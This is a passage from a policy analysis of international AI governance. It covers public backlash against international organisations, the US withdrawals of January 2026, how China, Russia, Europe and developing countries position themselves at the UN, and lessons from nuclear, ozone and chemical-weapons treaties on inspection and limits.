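There is good evidence that economic losses matter in some cases. Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig found that British regions that faced more competition from Chinese imports voted more heavily to leave the European Union in 2016. But in the study of elites and citizens, differences in social and economic status mattered most for economic bodies and in the United States. Lost factory jobs are a poor explanation for anger at the WHO and an even poorer one for the American vote against a panel of AI scientists.

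Liesbet Hooghe and Gary Marks put more weight on identity. They argue that European integration became contentious when it moved from technical matters to questions of who belongs to the community. In 2005, they found that people who felt attached only to their nation were more opposed to the EU, especially in countries whose political leaders were divided over Europe. People with a strong national identity can also support an international body until politicians tell them they have to choose between the two.

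Michael Zürn argues that the main cause is authority without enough consent. As international bodies began to make decisions that governments could not easily veto, people wanted a better justification than expertise, which institutions built for diplomats could not provide. This account fits the protests against the WTO and the International Monetary Fund. It fits the long-term figures less well, because international organisations gained authority for decades without a general fall in public belief in their legitimacy. It also can't explain why the WHO's non-binding recommendations caused such alarm in Washington. It may describe a risk for a future AI inspectorate better than the present backlash.

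The case that leaders influence public opinion of international organisations rests on experiments. A survey may find that hostile voters are poorer, more nationalistic and more Republican, but it can't easily show which of these made them hostile. In an experiment, researchers can test the effect of a politician's criticism by showing it to randomly chosen people and comparing them with people who didn't see it. Dellmuth and Tallberg conclude from such evidence that citizens adjust their opinion of international organisations when elites praise or criticise those organisations, though more in some conditions than others.

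American polls are consistent with this. The two parties were far apart on the UN, which Republican leaders have attacked for decades, but almost level on the weapons treaty, which the questionnaire described without naming the politicians who supported it. But years of criticism have had a limited effect on overall opinion. In figures published by Napolitan News Service, the UN's favourable rating stayed between 57% and 61% from 2023 to April 2026.

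Cues from politicians can't be the whole explanation, because politicians choose messages they expect to work, and a message about lost sovereignty works best on people who already have a strong national identity. Cues may matter more for AI than for the UN, since so many Americans have no preferred institution yet. If Republican leaders keep calling international AI rules a globalist scheme, the parties' agreement on the weapons treaty may not last.

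### Do populists leave international organisations?

Public hostility to international bodies matters most if it leads governments to leave them. Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas collected data on about 200 withdrawals from 493 international organisations since 1945. In 2019 they reported that states were more likely to leave when their foreign policy preferences had diverged from those of other members, or when other states had already left, and that nationalism at home was not the main driver.

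Seung-Whan Choi disputed this in 2022. He repeated the analysis with a different measure of nationalism and found that nationalist governments did leave more often. The answer therefore depends partly on how researchers measure nationalism, and with about 200 cases over seven decades, they can easily disagree.

Populism and nationalism are also separate ideas. A populist claims to speak for the people against a corrupt elite, and that elite may be entirely domestic. In 2019 Mark Copelovitch and Jon Pevehouse treated the combination of the two as the threat to international organisations. Even a leader who is both populist and nationalist has to consider what the country would lose by leaving one. Viktor Orbán, Hungary's prime minister, attacked the European Union for years while Hungary remained a member and received EU money. Hungary received no money from the International Criminal Court,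 and in April 2025 his government announced that it would leave the court.

The explanations can be hard to separate in a single case. About two weeks after Trump gave notice that the United States would leave the WHO, President Javier Milei announced that Argentina would leave too. This looks like one exit prompting another, as von Borzyskowski and Vabulas would expect, but Milei is also a populist and an ally of Trump.

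### The American withdrawals of January 2026

On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international bodies, 31 of them belonging to the UN. He had ordered a review of American memberships eleven months earlier. The White House said the bodies acted against American interests, and that many promoted climate policies and global governance that conflicted with American sovereignty. Secretary of State Marco Rubio also complained of waste, duplication and bad management.

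The order covers 66 bodies, about a third of the number of withdrawals that von Borzyskowski and Vabulas had counted, but the comparison overstates the order's scale because many of the 66 are informal forums or offices inside the UN, which their data leave out. A member can't resign from a UN department, so for the UN offices the order required officials to stop taking part and stop paying as far as the law allows.

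Some of the targets are well known, such as the UN's climate convention and its climate science panel. Others, like the International Cotton Advisory Committee and the International Lead and Zinc Study Group, are so obscure that public anger can't have had much to do with their inclusion. The list also contains the Science and Technology Center in Ukraine, which was founded to give former Soviet weapons scientists civilian work.

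The United States stayed in the International Telecommunication Union, which an American runs, and in the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries aren't secretly building nuclear weapons. The administration left many bodies whose goals it opposed, especially on climate, and stayed in some that served its purposes. This looks closer to what von Borzyskowski and Vabulas would predict than to a rejection of every international body.

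The order doesn't reflect a general public wish to withdraw from international organisations either. In the Chicago Council's 2025 survey, 76% of Americans called taking part in them an effective way to achieve the country's foreign policy goals. But the question didn't name any climate bodies, and people who hold that view could still want to leave a particular one.

### Unpaid dues

A government can also weaken an organisation without leaving it, by not paying its dues. The United Nations' *Fifth Committee (Administrative and Budgetary) Approves Five Texts* (2026) reports that members owed the regular budget a record $1.57 billion at the end of 2025. Secretary-General Guterres warned that the UN could run out of cash as early as July 2026. The United States, whose assessed share of the budget is 22%, owed most of the arrears.

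The UN's rules make the shortage worse, because it must credit unspent funds to members even if it never received the money. If the budget is $100 million, members pay $80 million, and the UN cuts its spending to $75 million to be safe, it has $5 million left but must take $25 million off members' future bills. In March 2026 the budget committee postponed a decision on suspending these credits. At the same session, the American delegate complained that "the UN loves its business-class travel."

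A powerful UN member loses very little influence by withholding money, because it can fall far behind on its dues before it risks losing its General Assembly vote, and a permanent member's Security Council veto doesn't depend on paying. An AI agency funded by national dues could face the same pressure from a country whose companies it was inspecting.

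## What China, Russia, Europe and developing countries accept and refuse

Unlike the US government, most governments say they want some international governance of AI, but they often do not support the rules that would restrict them most. Russia sponsors UN resolutions on AI for development but votes against those on AI in war. European governments wrote a binding AI treaty that excludes national defence.

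### China and the United Nations

In the Security Council's September 2026 debate, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, accused "certain major Powers" of using monopoly to keep their technological lead. He said AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people, according to dpa-AFX. He asked governments to promote open-source AI and told technology giants to accept regulation by law and oversight by the public.

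Beijing had been making this case for three years. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 opposed both exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI and the use of AI to interfere in other states' internal affairs. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution, backed by 140 countries, on helping developing countries gain access to AI, according to Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией*. *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that China published a "Xiong'an Vision" in October 2026, which again called for rules centred on the UN.

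World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) makes the argument more fully. China hosts the conference, and a Cambridge researcher co-led the report. It argues that national regulators struggle to control a technology that crosses borders easily, and that export controls make countries less willing to cooperate on safety. The second claim is plausible, because a government that can't buy chips has reason to suspect that the next safety rule is also meant to hold it back.

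China's position also serves its interests. Open-source cooperation helps Chinese companies win users abroad, and an end to export controls would give them better chips. The UN suits China too, because China has a veto in the Security Council and many supporters in the General Assembly. So far the UN's AI bodies can only advise, so China has given up very little by supporting them. The extent of its support will become clear only if the UN proposes a limit that would restrict Chinese companies in practice.

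Chinese rules on generative AI require its output to uphold "core socialist values". Beijing would probably cite "non-interference" to refuse any international rule that let foreigners judge how it censors chatbots or uses facial recognition. It could still accept a rule on biological weapons or loss of control, because such a rule would not affect those practices.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

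China has also set up its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. The UN secretary-general attended the signing. The founders included ten African and twelve Asian countries, along with Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, according to Arab48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026).

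Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared the plan with 14 other AI bodies and agreements. They scored how strongly each one emphasised five aims, and combined the scores as

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety).

The Chinese plan scored +2, the UN's panel and dialogue 0, and the EU's AI Act −2. The Chinese plan was open to any sovereign state, whereas bodies such as the Global Partnership on AI expect members to share democratic values. Guey and colleagues found no existing organisation that had open membership, did not test members' values and focused on development.

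The index is a crude measure, though. A body that fully emphasised all five aims would score +1, the same as one that emphasised only development. The formula also treats safety as the opposite of development, although China's action plan lists "safety and controllability" among its principles. Most of the researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and they scored the organisation from its founding statements, before it had taken any action.

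The organisation's powers are much less impressive than its membership. In June 2026 Guey and colleagues gave it one of five possible points for having a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and defined members. The July agreement has since settled who the founders are. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported in *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) that the organisation aims to promote cooperation and global governance and to keep AI beneficial, safe and fair. The report mentioned no power to inspect a laboratory or bind a member.

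An organisation without such powers could still have influence. If it pays for data centres and trains officials, members may adopt the technical standards that come with the help, just as the US government hopes that buyers of American AI will adopt American standards. Guey and colleagues describe its founding as "competitive regime creation", in which states unhappy with existing institutions build a rival. Building a rival is hard to reconcile with China's insistence on the UN's central role, although the founders promised to uphold the purposes of the UN Charter.

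### Inspection of Chinese laboratories

Any agreement to limit frontier AI would depend on whether China lets outsiders check its developers. Fu's appeal to technology giants doesn't show that it would, because legal regulation and public oversight can both be entirely domestic. China already requires safety assessments and labels for some AI products, and its own officials enforce those rules.

China's record on international inspection in other fields is mixed. It belongs to the Chemical Weapons Convention and admits the treaty's inspectors to its chemical plants. In February 2021 it let a team convened by the WHO visit the Wuhan Institute of Virology for a few hours. That July it rejected a WHO plan for a second study of the origins of COVID-19, which would have included audits of laboratories in Wuhan.

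China agreed to the chemical inspectors' procedure in advance, and the United States is subject to the same procedure. The WHO's audits would have applied only to China, after a disaster that American politicians were accusing it of causing. China might therefore accept AI inspectors under a reciprocal treaty and still refuse them after an accident. But AI laboratories hold more secrets than chemical plants, so even a reciprocal treaty would be harder for China to accept than chemical inspections were.

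### The Russian resolution

On 24 November 2026 the UN General Assembly's Second Committee, where all member states discuss economic and financial matters, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57. The UN counted 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), while Russian news reports gave 42. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft. Brazil, India and China voted for it, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026).

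The 13-point draft looks mild. It would affirm the UN's role in discussing non-military AI, support the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, and call for respect for human rights. It also opposes the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and corporations, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026).

The governments that voted no gave different reasons:

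- The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches over others.
- Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment. It also objected that Russia was trying to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before countries had discussed the substance.
- The United Kingdom said the vote showed a lack of consensus, which was true partly because Britain had voted no.
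- Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural.

Japan, Switzerland and Norway also voted no. The American vote fits a general refusal to give the UN a role in governing AI, but most of the other countries that voted no had supported the UN panel in February. Norway had even joined Finland in launching the September appeal for an international institution on frontier AI.

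*What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reported that several of the others are organising AI diplomacy themselves. Britain wants a single set of global principles and standards during its G20 presidency in 2027. Switzerland will host an AI summit in June 2027. Japan also plans a summit and promotes the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of principles and a code of conduct for generative AI. Japan may have seen little to gain from a Russian text when it already had a forum it preferred.

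Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador, said Western countries were using pretexts to delay decisions, especially on sharing technology. Procedural objections can hide opposition to the substance, and rich countries have resisted firm duties to share in other negotiations, including those on the WHO's pandemic annex. But countries outside the West also worried about procedure. Mexico voted for the draft but asked Russia and the other supporters to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the panel and the dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poor countries to take a meaningful part in the next dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

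Russia's 79 votes came from only 41% of the UN's members, whereas the Assembly had created the panel and the dialogue by consensus in August 2025, according to United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. A divided vote was a poor way for Russia to strengthen those bodies, if that was its aim, but a more useful way to show developing countries that the West opposed them.

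The full Assembly was due to vote on the draft in December. A reversal is unlikely because the same governments sit in both bodies. Even if adopted, the resolution would be only a recommendation.

### Russia and military AI

The Russian draft explicitly excludes military uses. In November 2024 another Assembly committee approved a text encouraging states to address the risks of military AI, such as an arms race or a war started by miscalculation. The text asked for voluntary cooperation and a report. 165 countries voted for it, and only Russia and North Korea voted against, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*.

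That month Russia also opposed a resolution on lethal autonomous weapons. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) said the text pursued an "unacceptable goal". Russia prefers to discuss these weapons in Geneva, under a treaty on conventional weapons whose members decide by consensus, which lets Russia block any result. In November 2026, states postponed UN talks on regulating AI weapons until 2028, according to 72news.ru.

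Russia has few frontier AI developers, so a limit on frontier models would have little direct effect on it. A limit on military AI would affect its army, which uses drones every day in Ukraine. Russia's participation therefore matters less to an agreement on frontier models than to one on weapons, where its refusal gives other countries a reason to refuse too.

### The European treaty and its exemptions

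European governments have gone furthest in accepting common AI rules. EU members are bound by the AI Act even if they voted against parts of it. A wider group has signed the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a treaty of the Council of Europe, which is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. The convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 and is the first international AI treaty that legally binds those who ratify it.

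Parties must ensure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must require risk assessments and make sure that people seriously affected by an AI system can challenge its decisions. The parties meet to review how they are applying the treaty, but they have no inspectors.

Sixteen countries and the EU have signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, among them Canada, Japan, Israel, Uruguay and, under Biden, the United States. The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. It apparently did not have enough ratifications by mid-2026.

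Its exemptions are broad:

- National defence is outside the treaty altogether.
- A party need not apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security, though these must still respect international law.
- Research and development are exempt until a system is available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
- Each party may choose between applying the treaty's duties directly to private companies and dealing with their risks by other measures.

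The research exemption, like the AI Act's exemption for testing, makes it doubtful that such a treaty would cover a breach like the one at Medicare. It could by itself exclude a company that trains a dangerous model and never releases it. The treaty was designed to protect rights, not to prevent a catastrophe, so this gap reflects its limited purpose more than a drafting mistake. The exemptions probably also made it easier for countries with large armies and AI industries to sign.

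Europe therefore resists much the same thing as Russia on defence, although most European governments support voluntary discussion of military AI and Russia votes against even that. European governments also guard their right to set rules for their own market. At the November session, Ireland objected to an amendment aimed at the EU's carbon border charge, which prices the emissions from making certain imports. The committee rejected the amendment by 110 votes to 50. Companies in poorer countries have to follow European rules that their governments had no part in writing, and some of those governments could object to AI rules for the same reason.

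### Who takes part in writing the rules

In 2024 the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts, examined seven prominent international AI initiatives and found that 118 of the UN's 193 members, mostly in the global South, took part in none of them. Only seven countries took part in all of them: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The experts counted initiatives outside the UN, such as the OECD principles and the Bletchley Declaration. They left out UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which all of that agency's members adopted in 2021. The finding therefore means that 118 countries were missing from the smaller groups in which the countries with advanced AI discuss it among themselves, not that they have had no say anywhere.

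Those groups also focused on different subjects. Guey and colleagues scored each initiative from 0 to 2 on how much it emphasised closing the global AI divide. Six of the eight led by Western or like-minded countries scored 0, and the other two scored 1. The African Union's strategy, the UN bodies and the Chinese proposals all scored 2.

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, told the General Assembly in September 2026 that AI must have "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye called for a UN convention on AI, and Singapore's foreign minister called for a framework convention on safeguards. Neither country trains leading frontier models, so a convention would restrict them less than the United States or China. It would also let them help draft the text before the large powers had settled it. But the United States and China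 could refuse to join, and a convention without them would do little about frontier models.

### When a safety rule becomes gatekeeping

Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, said his country took calls to slow frontier AI seriously but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". He meant that a few countries or companies could use safety as a reason to control who gets the technology. This adds a second drawback to precautions in the share-of-harm calculation, because a rule may make a country safer but leave it poorer and more dependent.

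The fear is more justified under some rules than others. Suppose the leading developers' models have a capability of 100 and a developing country's models have a capability of 40. If everyone agrees to stop at 100, the leaders wait and the developing country can catch up. If only companies that already have a licence may go above 50, the leaders stay ahead permanently. A ban on publishing the weights of models above 50 would have a similar effect, because countries that can't afford to train their own models rely on open ones.

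So a pause at the frontier is close to the opposite of gatekeeping, while licences, restrictions on open models and export controls can all amount to it. The Biden administration's short-lived limits on chip exports would have covered many developing countries. Some restrictions could still be justified, since a model that helps people make a virus is dangerous wherever it runs. But a government that asks other countries to go without such a model should be able to show them evidence of the danger and offer a safe substitute.

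Not every developing country supports caution. Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." President Milei of Argentina promised not to regulate pre-emptively. S. Jaishankar, India's foreign minister, defended each nation's right to develop its own models and deploy them according to its own priorities, which Jahangir and Hendrix describe as an emphasis on national AI ecosystems. India also voted for the Russian draft, so a government can want UN discussion and still intend to make its own decisions.

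### Computing power as a bargaining chip

Developing countries ask most often for skills, money and computing power. The UN's advisory body reported in 2024 that none of the 100 largest computing clusters able to train big AI models was in a developing country. The prime minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, backed a proposed UN fund for building AI capacity. At the August 2025 session, Iraq said on behalf of the developing countries of the Group of 77 and China that the group's flexibility in the negotiations did not mean it had given up on such help.

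Suminwa and South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, also linked AI to their countries' minerals. Congo mines more than half of the world's cobalt and suspended exports for months in 2025 to raise the price. But cobalt matters more for batteries than for AI chips, so Congo has only modest influence over AI companies through it. Developing countries have a stronger bargaining position on the misuse of AI, because rules against misuse work only if nearly every country adopts them.

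Rich countries could therefore offer computing power and access to models in exchange for safety rules. Diagnosing disease or translating school books takes far less computing power than training a frontier model, so rich countries could help a lot without creating new frontier developers. Larger clusters would be riskier because they would eventually allow more countries to build dangerous systems, so donors could ask for monitoring of their use. The offer would also have to be reliable. A country that depends on a donor's servers can lose access after the donor's next election, which is why India and others want their own.

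The United States would have to concede more in a bargain with China. China wants advanced chips, and if the United States eased its export controls in return for inspections, it would learn more about Chinese laboratories but lose some of its lead. Inspectors would also have to visit American laboratories, because Beijing is unlikely to accept inspections only in China.

| Group | What it wants | What it refuses | Bargain that could move it |
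|---|---|---|---|
| China | A central role for the UN, open models and an end to chip controls | Outside judgment of its domestic policies and rules that apply only to China | Easier access to chips in return for inspections that apply equally to the United States |
| Russia | Recognition as a leading power and access to technology | Limits on military AI, even voluntary ones so far | Military limits that bind NATO armies too, though probably not during the war in Ukraine |
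| The EU, the UK, Canada and Japan | Common safety standards, protection of human rights and independent science | UN texts that pre-empt agreed procedures, and binding limits on defence | Money and technology for poorer countries in return for their support for safety standards |
| Developing countries | Computing power, skills and a part in writing the rules | Safety rules that keep them permanently behind | Guaranteed access to safe models and computing power in return for rules against misuse |

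## When states have accepted international limits and inspection

Nearly every state has agreed to admit foreign inspectors to its nuclear and chemical plants, and every state has promised to stop making the chemicals that do the most damage to the ozone layer. But the first and most ambitious attempt to control a dangerous technology, made in 1946, failed.

### The Baruch Plan

In December 1945, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers agreed to set up a UN commission on atomic energy. The Soviet Union insisted that the commission answer to the Security Council on security matters. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* explains that the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council, whereas most members of the General Assembly leaned towards the Americans.

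An American committee under the diplomat Dean Acheson then worked out what to propose. According to the Y-12 National Security Complex, an American nuclear site, the committee's advisers, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, did not think inspection would be enough. If countries could run their own uranium plants, inspectors would have to prove what each plant was for. The advisers preferred an international authority that owned the dangerous materials and plants everywhere, so that any national plant would be a violation, whatever its purpose.

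President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan. Baruch added "immediate and certain" punishment for violators, which no state could veto, and announced the plan on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states ban atomic weapons first and discuss enforcement afterwards. Each plan put the first risk on the other side. The Soviet Union would have opened its mines and laboratories under Baruch's plan while the Americans still had bombs, whereas Gromyko's would have disarmed the Americans before anyone could check for Soviet bombs.

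Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Documents described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that he approved an offer of international inspection in November 1946, after his foreign minister reported that the Americans were criticising the Soviet position for not including inspection. The UN commission backed Baruch's proposals at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council prevented their adoption.

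*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. A fairer plan might also have failed. Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb.

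### Peaceful technology in return for inspection

In December 1953, when both superpowers had nuclear weapons, President Eisenhower proposed an international agency that would help countries use nuclear technology for electricity and medicine, and check that they didn't use this help to build bombs. Countries that already had nuclear weapons could keep them. The Soviet Union objected at first but later joined the talks, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957.

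India and several other countries resisted strong inspections, so the IAEA began by checking only the items that states or their suppliers placed under its supervision. Its model agreement for inspecting a country's whole nuclear industry came thirteen years after the agency was founded, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 made these wider inspections compulsory for members without nuclear weapons. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes the central bargain, in which those members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and the members that already had them promised in return to share peaceful technology and pursue disarmament. The bargain was openly unequal, because the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 could keep their weapons with no deadline for giving them up. India refused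 to join for this reason, and Israel and Pakistan also stayed out.

Other countries accepted the inequality in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because they mostly wanted assurance that their neighbours wouldn't build a bomb, and many had the protection of a superpower. They also won concessions. West Germany worried that Soviet inspectors would steal its industrial secrets. In December 1967 President Johnson offered to open American civilian nuclear plants to the same inspections, so that German companies wouldn't be at a disadvantage. Negotiators also initially limited the treaty to 25 years, and its members made it permanent in 1995.

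The superpowers' interests had changed since 1946. Each could now destroy the other, and both wanted to keep the number of nuclear states small. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is probably part of the reason, along with military alliances and pressure from the United States and the Soviet Union.

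### What nuclear inspectors count and what they missed

IAEA inspectors work much like auditors. For each plant they calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

The amount of plutonium unaccounted for at a nuclear site should be close to zero. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. Inspectors can easily count whole fuel assemblies at a power station, but they have to rely on measurements at a plant that dissolves used fuel to extract plutonium. If such a plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and the measurements are off by 1%, then 80 kg, enough for ten bombs, could go missing within the margin of error. Cameras and seals reduce this risk.

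An audit also can't find material that a state never declared. Iraq belonged to the NPT, and inspectors repeatedly found its declared uranium in order. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council forced it to let inspectors go wherever they wanted. They discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, some of it at Tuwaitha, a site the IAEA had been visiting for years. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that the IAEA checks whether declarations are both correct and complete. Before 1991, it had in practice checked little more than whether they were correct.

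In 1997 the IAEA's governing board approved the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information, access to more places and the right to take environmental samples that can reveal secret enrichment. It is voluntary, and about 140 states have brought it into force. Inspectors can also request a special inspection when they lack the information they need, as they did in North Korea in 1993 after samples contradicted its account of how much plutonium it had made. North Korea refused and later built bombs. The inspectors had detected the problem, but the IAEA has no power to enforce its findings, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes.

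### The Montreal Protocol

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In March 1985 governments signed a framework convention in Vienna that set no limits on CFCs. Two months later British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica.

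DuPont, the American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, announced its support for international limits in 1986. It could hope to sell the substitutes. The European Community, whose producers exported more, wanted weaker limits. In September 1987 negotiators in Montreal agreed to halve the use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated what this was worth to Americans, in 1985 dollars:

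| American choice | Benefit to the United States | Cost to the United States | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the cuts alone | $1,373 billion | $21 billion | $1,352 billion |
| Make them with the treaty's other members | $3,575 billion | $21 billion | $3,554 billion |

Most of the benefit came from preventing deaths from skin cancer, many of them far in the future, so the totals depend heavily on the value put on those lives. But the agency estimated that acting alone would bring benefits worth 65 times the cost, so the cuts would have been worth making even if it had overstated the benefits fiftyfold. The agency completed its analysis after the signing, but the president's economic advisers had reached a similar conclusion during the negotiations.

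By the share-of-harm calculation, the United States would have acted even if no other country did. It still had good reason to want a treaty, because other countries' cuts multiplied its benefit by 2.6 at no extra cost.

Countries with less to gain needed other reasons to join. The Montreal Protocol's members agreed to stop buying CFCs from outsiders and later to stop selling to them, so each new member left outsiders with a smaller market. Poorer countries got ten extra years to make the cuts. China and India still stayed out, because they wanted cheap refrigerators for their growing populations. In 1990 the rich members created a fund to pay poorer ones for the extra cost of switching, with up to $240 million for the first three years. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

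States even accepted a form of majority rule. Members can tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both rich and poor countries, and the decision binds those who voted against it. In practice, members have always decided by consensus.

Members of the Montreal Protocol report the CFCs they make and trade, and scientists measure the gases in the air, but no international inspectors visit the plants. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, one of the banned gases, had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the rise to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities took action. By measuring the air, scientists can check every country's reports without needing its government's permission.

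### The Chemical Weapons Convention

In 1984 the United States proposed a chemical weapons ban with inspections anywhere and at any time. The Soviet Union, which had long refused such inspections, accepted them in 1987. American officials then began to worry about their own secret sites and asked for more protection for them. Iraq's gas attacks in the 1980s, including one that killed thousands of people in the Kurdish town of Halabja in 1988, made a ban more urgent. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997. The Arms Control Association's *The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) at a Glance* lists 193 members.

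Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states must destroy their chemical weapons and declare factories that make or use listed chemicals. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks these declarations in routine inspections. According to a guide from India's National Authority for the convention, the company gives inspectors a briefing of up to three hours that covers confidentiality rules and any limits on access. The inspectors, accompanied by an escort team, can then ask questions, read records and request photographs.

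Inspectors need to know whether a factory is making or diverting listed chemicals, but not how it makes its products. In sensitive places, the hosts may therefore cover equipment, switch off computer screens or have a sample tested only for listed chemicals.

A **challenge inspection** lets any member demand a search of any site in another member state. The accused state gets as little as 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive, but it can negotiate over access for several days. The OPCW's executive council can stop a search only if three quarters of the council's members vote to stop it. The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirms that no member had requested one since 1997. At the time of the update, 51 members had not told the OPCW where its inspectors could enter their countries.

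A government that requests a challenge inspection may have to reveal its intelligence, and a search that found nothing would seem to clear the suspect. The accused could also demand a search in return. States have preferred to ask the OPCW for special missions, including in Syria. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States should have requested a challenge inspection in 2018 instead of bombing suspected Syrian sites. In March 2026 France and other members took the milder step of formally requesting clarification, as OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026) records. Routine inspections probably work better because no one has to make an accusation.

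Inspectors have also missed things under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Syria joined the convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents, which other countries helped to destroy. In January 2026, after the fall of Bashar al-Assad's government, inspectors visited a military base that held undeclared items, some of them possibly chemical weapons (OPCW, 2026). Russia finished destroying its declared 40,000 tonnes in September 2017. The British government says Russian agents used a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury five months later.

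The American chemical industry supported the convention. Companies had helped to write the inspection rules and did not want the public to associate them with poison gas. The convention bars members from trading the more dangerous listed chemicals with non-members, and the industry's association warned that American companies could lose $600 million a year in exports if the United States didn't join. The Senate approved the convention by 74 votes to 26, five days before it took effect. By contrast, American drug companies lobbied against inspections for biological weapons in the same decade because they feared losing trade secrets.

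The United States limited its consent with a 1998 law that lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids sending samples abroad for analysis. The OPCW has since also run short of money. TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026) reported that the organisation's director-general said in November 2026 that members owed about €20 million, a quarter of its budget, and that it would partly suspend operations from 1 December. Al-Ahed News' *Iran's Araghchi Slams US for Undermining Global Chemical Weapons Watchdog* (2026), from an outlet linked to Hezbollah, relayed a Reuters report citing an expert who said the United States had paid only 20% of its €17 million by October. If that is right, the United States owed €13.6 million, about two thirds of the shortfall.

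### Which conditions made the difference

| Condition | Baruch Plan (failed) | NPT | Montreal Protocol | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shock | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Cuban missile crisis, Chinese bomb | Antarctic ozone loss | Iraqi gas attacks |
| Leading states' own interest | American only | Both superpowers | Very strong for the United States | Both superpowers |
| A measurable object | Uranium and plutonium | Uranium and plutonium | CFC production | Listed chemicals, in part |
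| Few suppliers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Side payments | Shared peaceful technology | Shared peaceful technology | A fund and extra time | Few |
| Penalties for staying out | None | Weak at first | Trade restrictions | Trade restrictions |

The Baruch Plan failed even though it followed a shock, covered materials that could be measured, involved few suppliers and made an attractive offer. The most obvious difference from the agreements that succeeded is that the Soviet Union, which could block the plan, expected to do better without it. The Chemical Weapons Convention succeeded even though there were thousands of factories to monitor, so having few suppliers helps but isn't essential. Side payments and trade penalties mattered most for countries that had less to gain from the limit itself.

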